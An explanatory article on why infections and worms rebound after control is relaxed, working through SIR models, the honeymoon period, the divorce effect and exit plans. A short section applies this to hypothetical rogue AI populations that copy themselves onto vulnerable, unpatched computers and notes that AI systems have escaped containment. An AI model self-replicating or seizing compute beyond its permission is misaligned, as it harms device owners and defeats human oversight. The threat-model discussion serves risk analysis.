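# Rebound after suppression: how self-propagating threats return when control is relaxed, and whether rogue AI would do the same

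## Thresholds, susceptible hosts and what suppression changes

Rebound after suppression is the return of a self-propagating threat, such as an infectious disease or a computer worm, after the measures that controlled it weaken or stop. Much of the theory comes from work on endemic infections, which persist in a population year after year, as malaria and dengue do. A control programme against such an infection can work well for years and still leave people more vulnerable when it ends than they were before it began.

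Hollingsworth, Okamoto and Lloyd (2020) explain in *After the honeymoon, the divorce* that the reason is lost immunity. Many kinds of infection leave people immune after they recover, which slows the spread to everyone else. A programme that prevents infections without providing immunity another way stops this protection from building up. The loss is easy to miss while the programme runs because there are so few infections.

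AI systems that spread from computer to computer without permission would also be self-propagating. To judge whether suppressing them for a long time would build up the conditions for the same kind of rebound, we need a fairly exact account of what makes a threat grow or shrink. Epidemiology has had one for about a century.

### The SIR model

The account rests on the SIR model, which sorts a population into susceptible, infected and removed groups. Susceptible people can catch the infection, infected people can pass it on, and removed people have recovered and are immune. Babies join the susceptible group, people in every group die, and otherwise people move only from susceptible to infected to removed.

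Hethcote (2000), in *The Mathematics of Infectious Diseases*, credits W. H. Hamer with a 1906 model of recurring measles epidemics, perhaps the first to assume that new cases depend on the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infected ones. Ronald Ross wrote equations for malaria in 1911. The most important result here comes from Kermack and McKendrick, who showed in work published from 1926 onward that an epidemic can break out only if the density of susceptible people exceeds a critical value.

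Let N be the size of the population, S the number of susceptible people and I the number infected. In the version with births and deaths that Hollingsworth and colleagues use, the two numbers change over time as follows:

dS/dt = μ(N − S) − βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − (γ + μ)I

The term βSI/N, which appears in both lines, is the rate of new infections. Each infected person has β contacts per year close enough to pass on the infection, and a share S/N of those contacts are with someone susceptible. People recover at rate γ. Births and deaths both happen at rate μ, which keeps N constant. The susceptible group therefore gains μN newborns a year and loses μS people to death from other causes. The removed group needs no equation because its size is N − S − I.

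Hollingsworth and colleagues model a population of one million, an infection that lasts five days on average (γ = 73 per year) and an average lifespan of 60 years (μ = 0.0167 per year). In their main example β is 365 per year, or one infectious contact a day. Their simulations also include a small amount of infection from outside the population, equivalent to two extra infected people, so that the disease can return after it has almost vanished. The equations above omit this outside infection.

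### Why growth stops at 1/R0

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every host is susceptible and there is no control. In this model it equals β/(γ + μ), the rate of infectious contacts multiplied by the time a host stays infected. One infectious contact a day for five days gives R0 = 5.

Once some people are immune, part of those contacts go to waste. The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections per infected host under present conditions, and without control it is

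R = R0 × S/N

Hethcote calls R the replacement number and warns that the term "reproduction number" invites confusion with R0. R changes whenever someone falls ill, recovers or is born, while R0 stays fixed as long as the contact rate and the length of an infection don't change.

The second equation can now take a more useful form:

dI/dt = (γ + μ) × I × (R − 1)

The number of infected people rises when R is above 1 and falls when R is below 1. Since R is R0 times the susceptible fraction, the threshold is a susceptible fraction of 1/R0. With R0 = 5, that is 20%. An infected person has five infectious contacts on average, but four of them are with people who cannot catch the disease, so each case leads to one more. At 40% susceptible, each case would lead to two more on average, and at 10%, to half a case.

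The number of people infected now affects how fast the infection grows or shrinks, but not which of the two it does, because I multiplies the whole expression. A city with two infected residents and 30% of its people susceptible (R = 1.5) is heading into an outbreak, while one with two hundred infected and 20% susceptible (R = 1) is holding steady. Case counts, which health authorities usually watch, are therefore a poor guide to this risk. Ketcheson (2021) explains in *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention* that a population with no infection is in a stable state only if its susceptible fraction is at or below 1/R0. Above that fraction, a population with no cases can still have an outbreak if someone brings the infection back.

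An epidemic keeps infecting people after it stops growing. When R falls to 1, a large epidemic still has many infected people, each of whom will infect, on average, slightly fewer than one other. With R0 = 3, the value Ketcheson uses, growth stops once two thirds of the population have been infected, but an uncontrolled epidemic that starts in a fully susceptible population goes on to infect more than 90%.

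In a model without births, the susceptible fraction can only fall, and the infection dies out. If there are births, they keep refilling the susceptible pool, which is the set of hosts that the threat could infect now. The system can then settle at an endemic level, where R averages 1 and the susceptible fraction is 1/R0. With the numbers above, 200,000 of the million people are susceptible and only about 183 are infected at any one time. Each year about 16,700 births replace the 3,300 or so susceptible people who die of other causes and the 13,400 or so who catch the infection, so the pool stays the same size.

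A small, constant amount of infection therefore immunises enough people to keep the susceptible fraction at 20%. Without that infection, nearly everyone would eventually be susceptible.

The exact figure assumes that everyone mixes evenly, which is false of people and probably of computers. When Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, allowed for differences in age and social activity, they found that a population could reach herd immunity to COVID-19 after about 40% had been infected, well below earlier estimates. The most active people tend to catch the disease first, and their immunity blocks more transmission than the average person's would. A threshold still exists when mixing is uneven, but 1/R0 only roughly approximates it.

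### What control changes

If a programme cuts infectious contacts by a fraction ε, R becomes (1 − ε) × R0 × S/N. R is 1 at the endemic level, so halving contacts immediately lowers it to 0.5. With these numbers, the count of infected people then halves about every week, falling from 183 to below ten in roughly a month. In the simulation by Hollingsworth and colleagues, a 50% cut lasting a year kept the infection near zero throughout.

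The measure is fairly weak. In a fully susceptible population, it would leave each case causing 2.5 others, and the infection would spread fast. It succeeds here because 80% of the population are already immune, most of them through past infection.

The share of a population that must be immune to stop growth therefore depends on whether control is in force. *An integrated framework for building trustworthy data-driven epidemiological models*, a study of COVID-19 in New York City, defines a control reproduction number, Rc, as the average number of new infections per case in a fully susceptible population while control is in force. The required immune share is 1 − 1/Rc with control and 1 − 1/R0 without it. For R0 = 5 and a 50% cut in contacts, those shares are 60% and 80%.

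A control programme can keep R below 1 while immunity falls, which hides the risk of a rebound. Suppose immunity drops from 80% to 70% during a long programme because newborns arrive and few of them meet the infection. R is 0.75 while the programme runs, so cases keep falling and nothing looks wrong. When the programme stops, R rises to 1.5, compared with 1 before it began.

All this would be harmless if the infection could never come back, and public health has precise terms for how close a programme is to achieving that. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* reports the definitions agreed at a 1997 workshop. Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, as with smallpox, after which no one needs to keep up any measures. Elimination of an infection means zero cases in a defined area, with continued measures to prevent its return. The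 Carter Center, a health charity whose task force uses similar terms, gives polio in the Americas as an example. Suppression, which Dowdle calls control, means holding a threat at an acceptable low level through continuing effort, as health services do with diarrhoeal diseases. The workshop also defined extinction, where the agent no longer exists even in a laboratory, but had no example of it.

Only eradication removes the danger of a large susceptible pool, and it is rare. Hollingsworth and colleagues count two successes, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. Dowdle lists three conditions that make an infection a realistic candidate: an intervention that interrupts transmission, a practical test sensitive enough to detect infections that could spread, and no reservoir outside humans. Most infections fail at least one of these conditions, so their control has to continue more or less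 forever. Such long programmes run into budget cuts, fading public support and the evolution of resistance.

The protection that remains when a programme fails depends on how the programme worked. Immunising control, such as vaccination, takes hosts out of the susceptible pool. If a campaign has immunised 85% of a population against an infection with R0 = 5, R is at most 0.75, and stopping the campaign does not immediately raise it. R climbs back towards 1 only as unvaccinated children are born or the vaccine's protection wears off, which gives the authorities time to notice.

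Non-immunising control reduces spread but leaves hosts as susceptible as before. Insecticide spraying, for example, kills the mosquitoes that carry dengue but does not make people immune to it. Social distancing, isolation and preventive drugs are also non-immunising, since a person who stops taking the drugs becomes as susceptible as before. When this kind of control ends, contacts return to their old rate at once, exposing any susceptible hosts who have accumulated. Britton and colleagues likewise argue that very strict COVID-19 restrictions produce no herd immunity, and that infections resurge if governments ease them too quickly.

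The distinction applies fairly well to computers. Patching a machine immunises it by closing the hole that a worm uses. Taking down an infected server stops that server from spreading the worm but leaves every other unpatched machine vulnerable.

### Rogue AI and vulnerable compute

A rogue AI population is a set of AI systems that run and copy themselves outside the control of any responsible operator. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a system as a member once it is active and able to help add others. This includes existing AI systems that the population has recruited, but not a stolen file of model weights sitting on a disk. Members drop out when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access to a machine, or are detected and shut down. As with an infection, the population grows only if additions outpace losses.

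No such population is known to exist. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI systems have broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own containment, but treats full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

The hosts would be vulnerable compute, meaning computers that can run or support rogue AI and are open to takeover or unnoticed use because they are unpatched or poorly monitored. These may include cheap connected devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices.

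Vulnerable computers may behave like a susceptible pool, with new devices and newly discovered flaws playing the role of births, and patching the role of immunity. But in the SIR model, suppression lets the pool grow because infection was keeping it small, and it is unclear whether attacks by rogue AI would have that effect. If those attacks push owners to patch and monitor their machines, suppressing them for years would let vulnerable machines accumulate. If owners patch mainly for other reasons, such as ordinary cybercrime, the pool might be about the same size with or without suppression. Crawley and Tanaka's basic model can't be used to tell which would happen, because it assumes that computers to take over never run short.

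## How susceptible hosts accumulate while a threat is suppressed

During suppression, hosts keep joining the susceptible pool, but few leave it by becoming immune. The pool's size when control ends therefore depends on how fast new hosts join it and how long suppression lasted.

### Where new susceptible hosts come from

Births are the simplest source of susceptible hosts. Most newborns have some protection from their mothers' antibodies for a few months and then become susceptible. People who move in from places without the infection also add to the number of susceptible people. With the 60-year lifespan that Hollingsworth and colleagues assume, births each year equal about 1.7% of the population, so this number grows slowly and steadily. Vaccinating infants reduces the number added by births.

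Recovered people become susceptible again when their immunity wanes. Modellers represent this by letting the removed group flow back into the susceptible group, which turns the SIR model into an SIRS model. Protection from vaccines can fade in the same way. *Collateral effects of COVID-19 pandemic control on the US infectious disease landscape* (Brett and Rohani, 2025) combines unvaccinated births and lost immunity into a single inflow rate, because both add people to the susceptible group.

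A pathogen can also change until old immunity no longer works against it. Influenza does this through antigenic drift, the gradual mutation of the parts of the virus that antibodies recognise. An SIRS model can treat drift as another form of waning, but drift requires the virus to keep multiplying somewhere, so suppression might slow it while births and fading immunity continue. Baker, Park and colleagues (2020) suggested in *The impact of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions on the future dynamics* that drift might slow during the COVID-19 restrictions and then rebound, although their model did not include this.

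The pool of susceptible people refills much faster for some infections than for others. *Long-term benefits of nonpharmaceutical interventions for endemic infections* (Baker, Saad-Roy et al., 2022) compares an influenza-like infection with one resembling respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections in young infants. The influenza-like infection has an R0 of about 1.8 and leaves people immune for 40 weeks on average. At the endemic level, about 56% of the population are susceptible and most of the rest are immune. Each week, one in forty immune people loses protection, which adds about 1.1% of the population to the pool.

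The RSV-like infection has an R0 of 7 and gives long-lasting immunity, so only births refill its pool of susceptible people. With a 60-year lifespan, births would take about nine months to add as many susceptible people as the influenza-like pool gains in a week.

*Susceptible host dynamics explain pathogen resilience to perturbations* (2026) used surveillance data from Hong Kong, Canada, Korea and the United States to estimate how fast common respiratory infections return to their old patterns after a disturbance. Infections return sooner when their pool of susceptible hosts refills faster.

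When susceptible hosts accumulate slowly, a rebound takes longer to build, but R can eventually rise further. R can never exceed R0, so even endless suppression could raise it from 1 to at most 1.8 for the influenza-like infection and 7 for the RSV-like infection.

### The refill curve

When transmission is near zero, the SIR equations give a simple formula for the size of the pool. Let s be the susceptible fraction, S/N. Setting the number of infected people to zero in the equation for S and dividing by N leaves

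ds/dt = μ(1 − s)

Almost everyone outside the pool is now immune, so 1 − s is the immune fraction. It shrinks at rate μ, because immune people die and susceptible newborns replace them. A quantity that shrinks at a constant rate decays exponentially, so if the susceptible fraction is s₀ when suppression begins, then after t years

s(t) = 1 − (1 − s₀)e^(−μt)

If immunity also wanes at a constant rate ω, μ + ω takes the place of μ.

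In the main example from Hollingsworth and colleagues, R0 is 5, so the susceptible fraction starts at 0.20. A programme then halves transmission for one year, after which the formula gives a fraction of 1 − 0.80 × e^(−1/60), or about 0.213. A few hundred of the million people still catch the disease that year, too few to change the result noticeably.

When the programme ends, R is therefore 5 × 0.213, or about 1.07. If the infection were absent for another six months, the susceptible fraction would reach 0.22 and R would be about 1.10.

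These changes are small, but they add up if suppression continues. The table applies the formula to the same infection, assuming the control keeps transmission near zero throughout. The last column shows how fast cases would grow just after the control is lifted.

| Years of suppression | Susceptible fraction | R on release | Time for cases to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.00 | no growth |
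| 1 | 0.213 | 1.07 | 52 days |
| 5 | 0.264 | 1.32 | 11 days |
| 10 | 0.323 | 1.61 | 6 days |
| 20 | 0.427 | 2.13 | 3 days |

Over the first few years the curve is almost straight, and R rises above 1 by about R0 × the yearly inflow each year, which here is 5 × 0.0133, or about 0.07. The growth rate of cases is the amount by which R exceeds 1, divided by the length of an infection. Brett and Rohani likewise find that the speed of a rebound depends on R0, the infectious period and the inflow of susceptible people.

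### Why cases stay low after control ends

In the one-year example, ending control doubles R at once, from about 0.53 to 1.07, but infections stay low at first. Only about two people in the million are infected that day, and at this R their number doubles about every seven weeks, far more slowly than it fell when the programme began.

If we run the equations with the settings that Hollingsworth and colleagues use, including the steady trickle of infection from outside, about 60 people are infected ten weeks after release. The number returns to its old level of 183 after about four months. The outbreak becomes large around month 18, half a year after the programme ended.

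Three months after control stops, about 90 people are infected, half the number before the programme began. The count is low because of last year's control, but R has been above 1 since the day that control stopped, so a health official would be wrong to read the low count as a lasting benefit. While few people catch the infection, births continue to add susceptible people, and R climbs to about 1.08 before the returning epidemic starts to infect susceptible people faster than births replace them.

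The delay can be longer when mosquitoes carry the infection. Hollingsworth and colleagues also simulated a seasonal mosquito-borne infection, with one year of insecticide that halved the mosquitoes' lifespan. No seasonal outbreak occurred for the next two years, but a major one followed in the third. A field trial that stopped collecting data a year after spraying ended would have missed it. Hollingsworth and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor both susceptibility and cases after such trials.

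Infections with long-lasting immunity, slow transmission from one person to the next or a low R0 tend to return late. Brett and Rohani use these properties to explain why whooping cough, mumps and chickenpox stayed below expected levels in the United States even when people were mixing enough to spread new COVID-19 variants. They also simulated a 50% cut in transmission that gradually faded. Total whooping cough cases since the cut took about four years to come within 10% of what they would have been without it, and influenza A cases took one to two years.

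### How infection returns

A large susceptible pool can't produce an outbreak without a source of infection. The infection may have survived at a low level inside the population, or it may arrive from elsewhere. In the one-year example, the number infected returns to 183 about four months after release, helped by infection from outside. Without that outside source, the two people still infected at release would need about eight months to bring the number back to 183, even if their chain of infections never broke.

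In reality it might well break, because the equations treat infection as a continuous quantity, but an infected person may recover without infecting anybody. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* gives the standard estimate that one case arriving in a fully susceptible population starts a major epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R0 if R0 is above 1, and zero otherwise. If some people are immune, R replaces R0.

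The estimate follows from asking what happens first. An infected person recovers before infecting anyone with probability 1/(1 + R), and infects someone before recovering with probability R/(1 + R). After a new infection there are two infected people, and the outbreak fails only if both of their chains die out. If q is the probability that one person's chain dies out, then

q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R)

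When R is above 1, the relevant solution is q = 1/R, so the chance of a major epidemic is 1 − 1/R.

With R at 1.07, a single imported case has about a 6% chance of starting an epidemic, and ten separate imported cases would all fail to start one about half the time. R may therefore be above 1 even in a town where several cases have been imported since control ended without starting an epidemic. After ten years of suppression, with R at 1.61, the chance from one case is about 38%.

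Repeated importation makes up for these poor odds. After release in the one-year example, the outside source causes about three infections a week, so one should take hold within a month or two on average.

Influenza during the COVID-19 pandemic shows where such infections can come from. *Human seasonal influenza under COVID-19* used genetic sequences from 2018 to 2021 to trace which viruses descended from those circulating in March 2020. It identified more than 60 surviving lineages, though about half were each identified from a single sequence. Most came from viruses already circulating in the same country or region, which suggests that influenza persisted in some densely populated places without being reintroduced from elsewhere. Many lineages may have died out by the end of the 2020–21 northern winter, but two major ones were still being detected in mid-2021.

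A few surviving lineages are enough to restart epidemics elsewhere when people travel. *Where has all the influenza gone?*, a study of Australia in 2020, warned that influenza still circulating in Cambodia and Bangladesh could bring back annual epidemics once global travel resumed. Strict border controls delay the virus's return, but the number of susceptible people keeps growing while they are in place.

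### The honeymoon period

An infection can return while control is still in force. A measure that cuts transmission by a fraction ε holds R below 1 only while the susceptible fraction is below 1/((1 − ε)R0). With R0 = 5 and a 20% cut, that limit is 0.25. If transmission stays near zero in the meantime, the refill curve reaches this limit in just under four years. With a 50% cut, the limit is 0.40, which takes about 17 years to reach. Only a cut of more than 80% keeps R below 1 however large the susceptible fraction becomes.

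Until the pool of susceptible hosts reaches the limit, a partial measure works far better than it will in the long run. McLean and Anderson (1988) named this phase the honeymoon period in *Measles in developing countries. Part II. The predicted impact of mass vaccination*. They modelled vaccination, an immunising control, in a fast-growing population. In their simulations, programmes that vaccinated 50%, 75% or 80% of susceptible nine-month-olds each produced several years of very low incidence, followed by a return to regular epidemics.

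Before vaccination begins, the number of susceptible people rises and falls around the threshold at which measles can spread. Vaccination makes many infants immune without their catching the disease, so fewer children join the susceptible population and measles becomes rare for some years, known as the honeymoon period. But the children whom the programme misses still accumulate, and eventually there are enough of them to sustain an epidemic. Higher coverage lengthens the honeymoon period because susceptible children accumulate more slowly.

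McLean and Anderson therefore warned that a major epidemic a few years into a successful vaccination campaign does not necessarily mean that fewer parents are having their children vaccinated. In their model, such an epidemic can occur even when coverage stays constant. Vaccination still reduces illness and death in the long run, but by less than the early results suggest.

The honeymoon can last decades if vaccine protection fades. *The honeymoon period after mass vaccination* (Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay, 2020) modelled a programme that vaccinates 90% of newborns. With a vaccine whose protection wanes, infections stayed below their eventual level for about 50 years. A vaccine that fails completely in some people and protects the rest for life led to the same eventual level, but infections swung much less on the way. One likely reason is that people whose vaccination fails are susceptible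 from birth, while those whose protection wanes become susceptible years later.

In Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay's model, the number of infected people barely changed during the honeymoon period while the susceptible fraction did change, so the eventual resurgence can seem to come without warning. They point to whooping cough in Massachusetts as a possible real example, where reported cases stayed low for about ten years before the disease returned.

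Control that doesn't immunise people also has a honeymoon period. Baker, Saad-Roy and colleagues simulated a permanent 20% cut in transmission, such as lasting mask-wearing might achieve. Cases fell sharply at first, but influenza-like epidemics returned after one to two years and RSV-like epidemics after three to four. The returning influenza epidemics had lower peaks than before, while the RSV epidemics were about as large as without control.

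The long-run benefit is small because nearly everyone still catches an infection like RSV eventually. Reducing contacts delays a person's infection, and the pool of susceptible people grows until new infections again keep pace with new arrivals to the pool. In the simple SIR model, the long-run number of infected people is proportional to 1 − 1/R0, and control that cuts transmission by a fraction ε replaces R0 with (1 − ε)R0. A 10% cut in transmission therefore reduces infections by 11% if R0 is 2, but by only 6% if R0 is 3. For the infection with R0 = 5, a permanent 50% cut would at first reduce the number of infected people from 183 to about two, but the number would eventually settle at around 137.

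Susceptible hosts still accumulate when a programme reacts to each outbreak as it appears. Hollingsworth and colleagues simulated a programme that cut transmission by 90% for a month whenever more than 200 people in a million had the infection. As the susceptible pool grew, the infection returned sooner after each round, and the programme used up its twelve months of treatment within four years.

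After the honeymoon, vaccination and contact reduction leave different fractions of the population susceptible. Akhavan Kharazian and Magpantay prove that, as long as the infection persists, vaccination eventually brings the susceptible fraction back to 1/R0, whatever the coverage. If the programme then stops, R starts from 1. After a long 50% cut in contacts, the susceptible fraction settles at twice 1/R0. Infections are by then only a quarter below their old level, so the cut may look nearly useless, but ending it would immediately raise R from 1 to 2.

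## When a rebound exceeds the earlier level

Researchers use the word "overshoot" for several different things, and an epidemic can show one of them without the others. In peak overshoot, more people are infected at the height of a rebound than before suppression began. In the divorce effect, the total number of infections since control started is, for some time, higher than it would have been without control. Epidemic overshoot is the number of people who catch an infection after R has fallen to 1, so it can occur with a new disease that has no earlier level to exceed.

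### Infections after growth stops

Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) point out in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that people who have not yet been infected face the greatest risk when R falls to 1, because the number of infected people peaks then.

In a population that starts fully susceptible and has no births, epidemic overshoot as a fraction of the population is

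overshoot = 1/R0 − s∞

Here 1/R0 is the fraction susceptible at the epidemic's peak, and s∞, the fraction still susceptible when it ends, solves s∞ = e^(−R0(1 − s∞)).

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* that the overshoot cannot exceed about 30% of the population. It is largest when R0 is about 2.15. In that case, about 54% of people have caught the infection by the time R falls to 1, and 83% have by the end. The overshoot is smaller at lower R0 because the whole epidemic is smaller, and at higher R0 because so many people catch the infection before the peak that few are left to catch it afterwards. With R0 = 5, it is about 19%.

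Nguyen and colleagues compared this result with the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus, Brazil, where the virus met few restrictions. They estimated R0 at 2.3, for which the model predicts an overshoot of about 29%. Antibody data suggested that 36% of residents had caught the virus by the time R first fell to 1, and that another 30% caught it by mid-August 2020. The match is rough because R stayed near 1 for months and they had to choose a date for the end of the wave.

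When an endemic infection returns after suppression, far fewer people are susceptible, so epidemic overshoot is smaller. In the earlier example of an infection with R0 = 5 in a population of one million, 22% of people are susceptible after 18 months without transmission. If the infection returns then, and we ignore births during the outbreak, about 39,000 people catch it. The first 20,000 infections bring the susceptible fraction down to 20%, where R is 1. The other 19,000 are epidemic overshoot, and they leave about 18% of the population susceptible.

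### How high the peak is

The SIR equations also give the largest fraction of the population infected at one time. If s is the susceptible fraction when the infection returns, and few people are infected at that point, the formula in *Minimizing the Epidemic Final Size while Containing the Infected Peak Prevalence* (2021) reduces to

peak ≈ s − (1/R0)(1 + ln(R0 × s))

With R0 = 5 and s = 0.22, the peak is 0.22 − 0.2 × (1 + 0.0953), or about 0.00094. That is 940 people in a million, roughly five times the endemic level of 183. An increase of two percentage points in the susceptible fraction is enough to cause a peak this high.

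For small rebounds, the peak is close to (R − 1)²/(2R0), where R is the effective reproduction number just as the infection returns. Doubling the amount by which R exceeds 1 therefore makes the peak about four times as high. The table shows results from the full formula for the same infection after longer periods without transmission.

| Years without transmission | Susceptible fraction | Peak number infected, per million | Multiple of the endemic level |
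|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.220 | 940 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.264 | 8,500 | 46 |
| 10 | 0.323 | 27,000 | 150 |
| 20 | 0.427 | 75,000 | 410 |

The multiples are large partly because the endemic level is low. After 20 years, 7.5% of the population would be infected at the same time, still far below the 48% that the formula gives for a population with no immunity.

For the one-year programme in the main example, the full equations give a peak of just over 1,000 infected people, roughly six times the endemic level, nine or ten months after control ends. The simple formula comes close because two of its errors partly cancel. It assumes that the susceptible fraction reaches 22% before the infection returns, which is slightly too high, but it ignores births and imported infections during the outbreak, which raise the peak.

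The formula also assumes that an infected person's chance of recovering on any given day doesn't depend on how long they have been infected. The length of many real infections varies less than this assumption implies. In *Approximating Peak Prevalence in Multistage SIR Epidemics*, Tverskoi, Gothard and Rempala (2026) found that when everyone is infectious for nearly the same length of time, the peak is about twice as high as the formula gives. The factor of two is less accurate for sharply peaked epidemics. The endemic level stays the same because it depends only on the average length of an infection. If every infection lasted exactly five days, the peak in the 22% example would therefore be nearer ten times the endemic level than five.

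The formula also assumes even mixing, so the multiples in the table show how quickly the danger grows but are not forecasts for any particular disease.

### The divorce effect

A high peak does not prove that a programme caused more infections than it prevented, since it may have prevented many before the peak arrived. To compare totals, Hollingsworth and colleagues use relative cumulative incidence, or RCI:

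RCI = infections since control began ÷ infections over the same period without control

An RCI above 1 is the divorce effect. In the paper's main example, a 50% cut in transmission for one year, the RCI fell towards 0 while infections were rare. It then rose to about 1.4 in the later outbreak, meaning that about 40% more infections had occurred since the start of the programme than would have occurred without it. The RCI stayed above 1 for about two years.

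We can see why by counting the people who enter and leave the susceptible pool. Over any period,

infections = births − deaths of susceptible people − growth of the susceptible pool

Without control, the pool of susceptible people in this example stays at 200,000. A programme does not change the number of births, and over a few years it hardly changes how many susceptible people die. Total infections since control began are therefore above the no-control total almost exactly when the pool is below 200,000. If an outbreak shrinks the pool to 181,000, there have been about 19,000 more infections than there would have been without control.

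Epidemic overshoot pushes the pool below its old size and so causes the divorce effect. If the outbreak stopped as soon as R reached 1, the rebound would produce roughly as many infections as the programme had prevented.

Hollingsworth and colleagues varied R0 and the length of a control that stopped transmission completely. The divorce effect occurred for every R0 below 20 as long as control lasted less than 20 years, and the RCI typically peaked between 1.2 and 1.6. Only programmes that lasted for decades avoided the effect, and infections with a low R0 needed the longest programmes. During such long programmes, many people live and die without catching the infection, and later outbreaks cannot cancel that benefit.

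For R0 = 5 and programmes of up to about five years, weak and strong control measures led to similar peaks in the RCI, because even a weak measure keeps infections low during the honeymoon period. Weak measures that continued for longer had a smaller divorce effect, because outbreaks during the programme had already reduced the susceptible pool.

If transmission is seasonal, the maximum RCI depends heavily on when control ends. In one set of simulations with R0 = 10, it was about 1.7 when a one-year programme ended on day 515 and about 1.4 when the programme ended on day 700. The best time to stop was shortly after the yearly peak in transmission. In the mosquito-borne example, a year of insecticide was followed by a major outbreak in the third year, which peaked at about eight times the usual seasonal level. The RCI reached about 1.5 and remained above 1 until year seven.

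The effect also appeared in models with waning immunity, with realistic mixing between age groups, and with growing or shrinking populations. It disappeared when infection from outside was roughly as strong as the endemic infection.

Immunising control did not produce a divorce effect in these models, even when protection was fairly short-lived. Vaccinated people leave the susceptible pool without being infected, so they do not add to the total. Hollingsworth and colleagues simulated a programme that vaccinated half of all newborns for one year and then stopped. This led to peak overshoot, with later outbreaks rising above the endemic level, but the RCI never exceeded 1.

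All these results come from simulations, and the effect would be hard to detect in practice. Researchers usually compare infections over short periods instead of adding them up from the start of a programme. Dengue also varies greatly from year to year, and control often fails during wars or natural disasters, when records are poor and many other things affect health.

When the divorce effect occurs, it does not last. After the large outbreak, infections stay rare for a while as the susceptible pool refills, and the RCI drops below 1 again. It then swings above and below 1 by smaller and smaller amounts. The RCI approaches 1 because the number of extra infections is limited by how far the susceptible pool can shrink, while the total number of infections without control keeps growing.

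In the long run, then, a temporary programme mostly postpones infections. This can still be very useful if a vaccine or a better treatment arrives in the meantime, and an RCI just below 1 after many years may mean that many infections were prevented. But a hospital that could handle the endemic level may be unable to cope with several times as many patients at once. Postponement can also do harm if an infection is more dangerous later in life. Rubella, for example, can severely damage an unborn child if the mother catches it during pregnancy.

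### Infections that leave no immunity

Some infections, such as gonorrhoea, leave people with little or no immunity after recovery. Modellers describe these infections with the SIS model, in which people move from susceptible to infected and back to susceptible. If an owner removes malware from a computer without patching it, the computer likewise remains about as susceptible as before.

Everyone in this model is either infected or susceptible. If i is the infected fraction, the susceptible fraction is 1 − i, and without control

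R = R0 × (1 − i)

R is above 1 whenever i is below the endemic level, 1 − 1/R0 (*Recent Advances in Epidemic Modeling*, 2021). When control ends, infections rise and R falls. R reaches 1 exactly when infections return to their old level, so growth stops there. *Various Logistic Curves in SIS and SIR Models* (Shigemoto, 2022) shows that the rise follows an exact logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off without passing its upper limit.

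With R0 = 5, the endemic level is 80% of the population. If a programme reduces this to 1% and then ends, the infection returns along the same curve whether the programme lasted one year or ten, because nobody had any immunity to lose. There is no peak overshoot and no divorce effect, so later infections do not cancel out the ones the programme prevented.

If recovery leads to immunity, the number of infected people can return to its old level while the susceptible fraction is still above 1/R0, and infections then keep rising. In the SIR model with births, each epidemic reduces the susceptible pool, births refill it, and a less severe epidemic follows, until the infection settles at its endemic level (*Statistical physics of vaccination*, 2016). For the infection in the main example, the paper's formula gives a gap of about 2.8 years between epidemics once they have become small. In the SIRS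 model, where immunity wanes, infections can also swing above and below the endemic level before settling (*Oscillation in the SIRS model*, 2025).

An SIS infection may still return at a higher level than before if the population has grown or people have more contacts. But it would have reached that level without suppression too.

### How caution changes a rebound

People who hear that an infection is spreading often avoid crowds or wear masks, which the basic SIR model ignores. *Economics and Epidemics* (2026) compares that model with one in which people weigh the cost of becoming infected. In the basic model, infections rise until the susceptible fraction falls to 40%, which takes four to five weeks. The most cautious population shown takes eight to nine weeks to reach the same fraction. Its infections start falling well before then, and fewer people catch the disease after the 40% mark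 than in the basic model.

Caution can eliminate epidemic overshoot. The model in *The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) divides susceptible people into protected and unprotected groups. People adopt protection faster when more of the population is infected, and drop it at a steady rate as they tire of it. If protection is effective, widespread and long-lasting enough, the final number infected equals the number needed to bring R down to 1 without protection.

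The epidemic may come in several waves. As infections fall, people relax, and if too many are still susceptible, infections rise again. The model produces these waves without any births or waning immunity. In the model, more caution usually reduces the final number of infections, but in a small range of settings, a larger share of cautious people slightly increases it. Historical evidence for such waves is limited. One possible case is a plague outbreak in a London parish in 1636, where a smaller wave followed the relaxation of quarantine.

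People become cautious in this way only when they notice an infection. After long suppression there are few cases to notice, so caution would do little to stop a rebound from starting. If people learn about the outbreak in time, caution could lower the peak and reduce the number of infections after it.

### Ending control with a smaller rebound

Once susceptible people have accumulated, the surest way to prevent a rebound is to continue control until a vaccine can immunise them. Hollingsworth and colleagues recommend that health authorities prepare an exit plan for programmes that may have to end before then. They tested three plans against a seasonal infection with R0 = 5. Each plan had twelve treatments, each of which cut transmission by 90% for one month.

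Under the annual plan, treatment took place each year at the peak of transmission. It prevented the first year's outbreak, but the outbreaks between later treatments grew larger than those before the programme. Each new treatment cut them short before the RCI rose above 1. When the treatments ended, a large outbreak followed and the RCI exceeded 1.

The reactive plan, which treated each outbreak as it appeared, kept the RCI lower than the annual plan did while treatment continued. But this let the susceptible pool grow larger, and the final outbreak and the maximum RCI were both worse.

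For the third plan, the researchers simulated every possible starting day within a year of the previous treatment and chose the one with the lowest maximum RCI. The first three treatments came in quick succession, and the rest came just after outbreaks had peaked. This nearly eliminated the divorce effect, but only because the later treatments prevented so few infections. Large outbreaks still occurred every year.

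None of the plans both kept infections low and avoided the later harm. Authorities can still reduce the damage by choosing when to act. Most research on timing concerns a single temporary measure against a new disease, and the best date to act depends on the goal.

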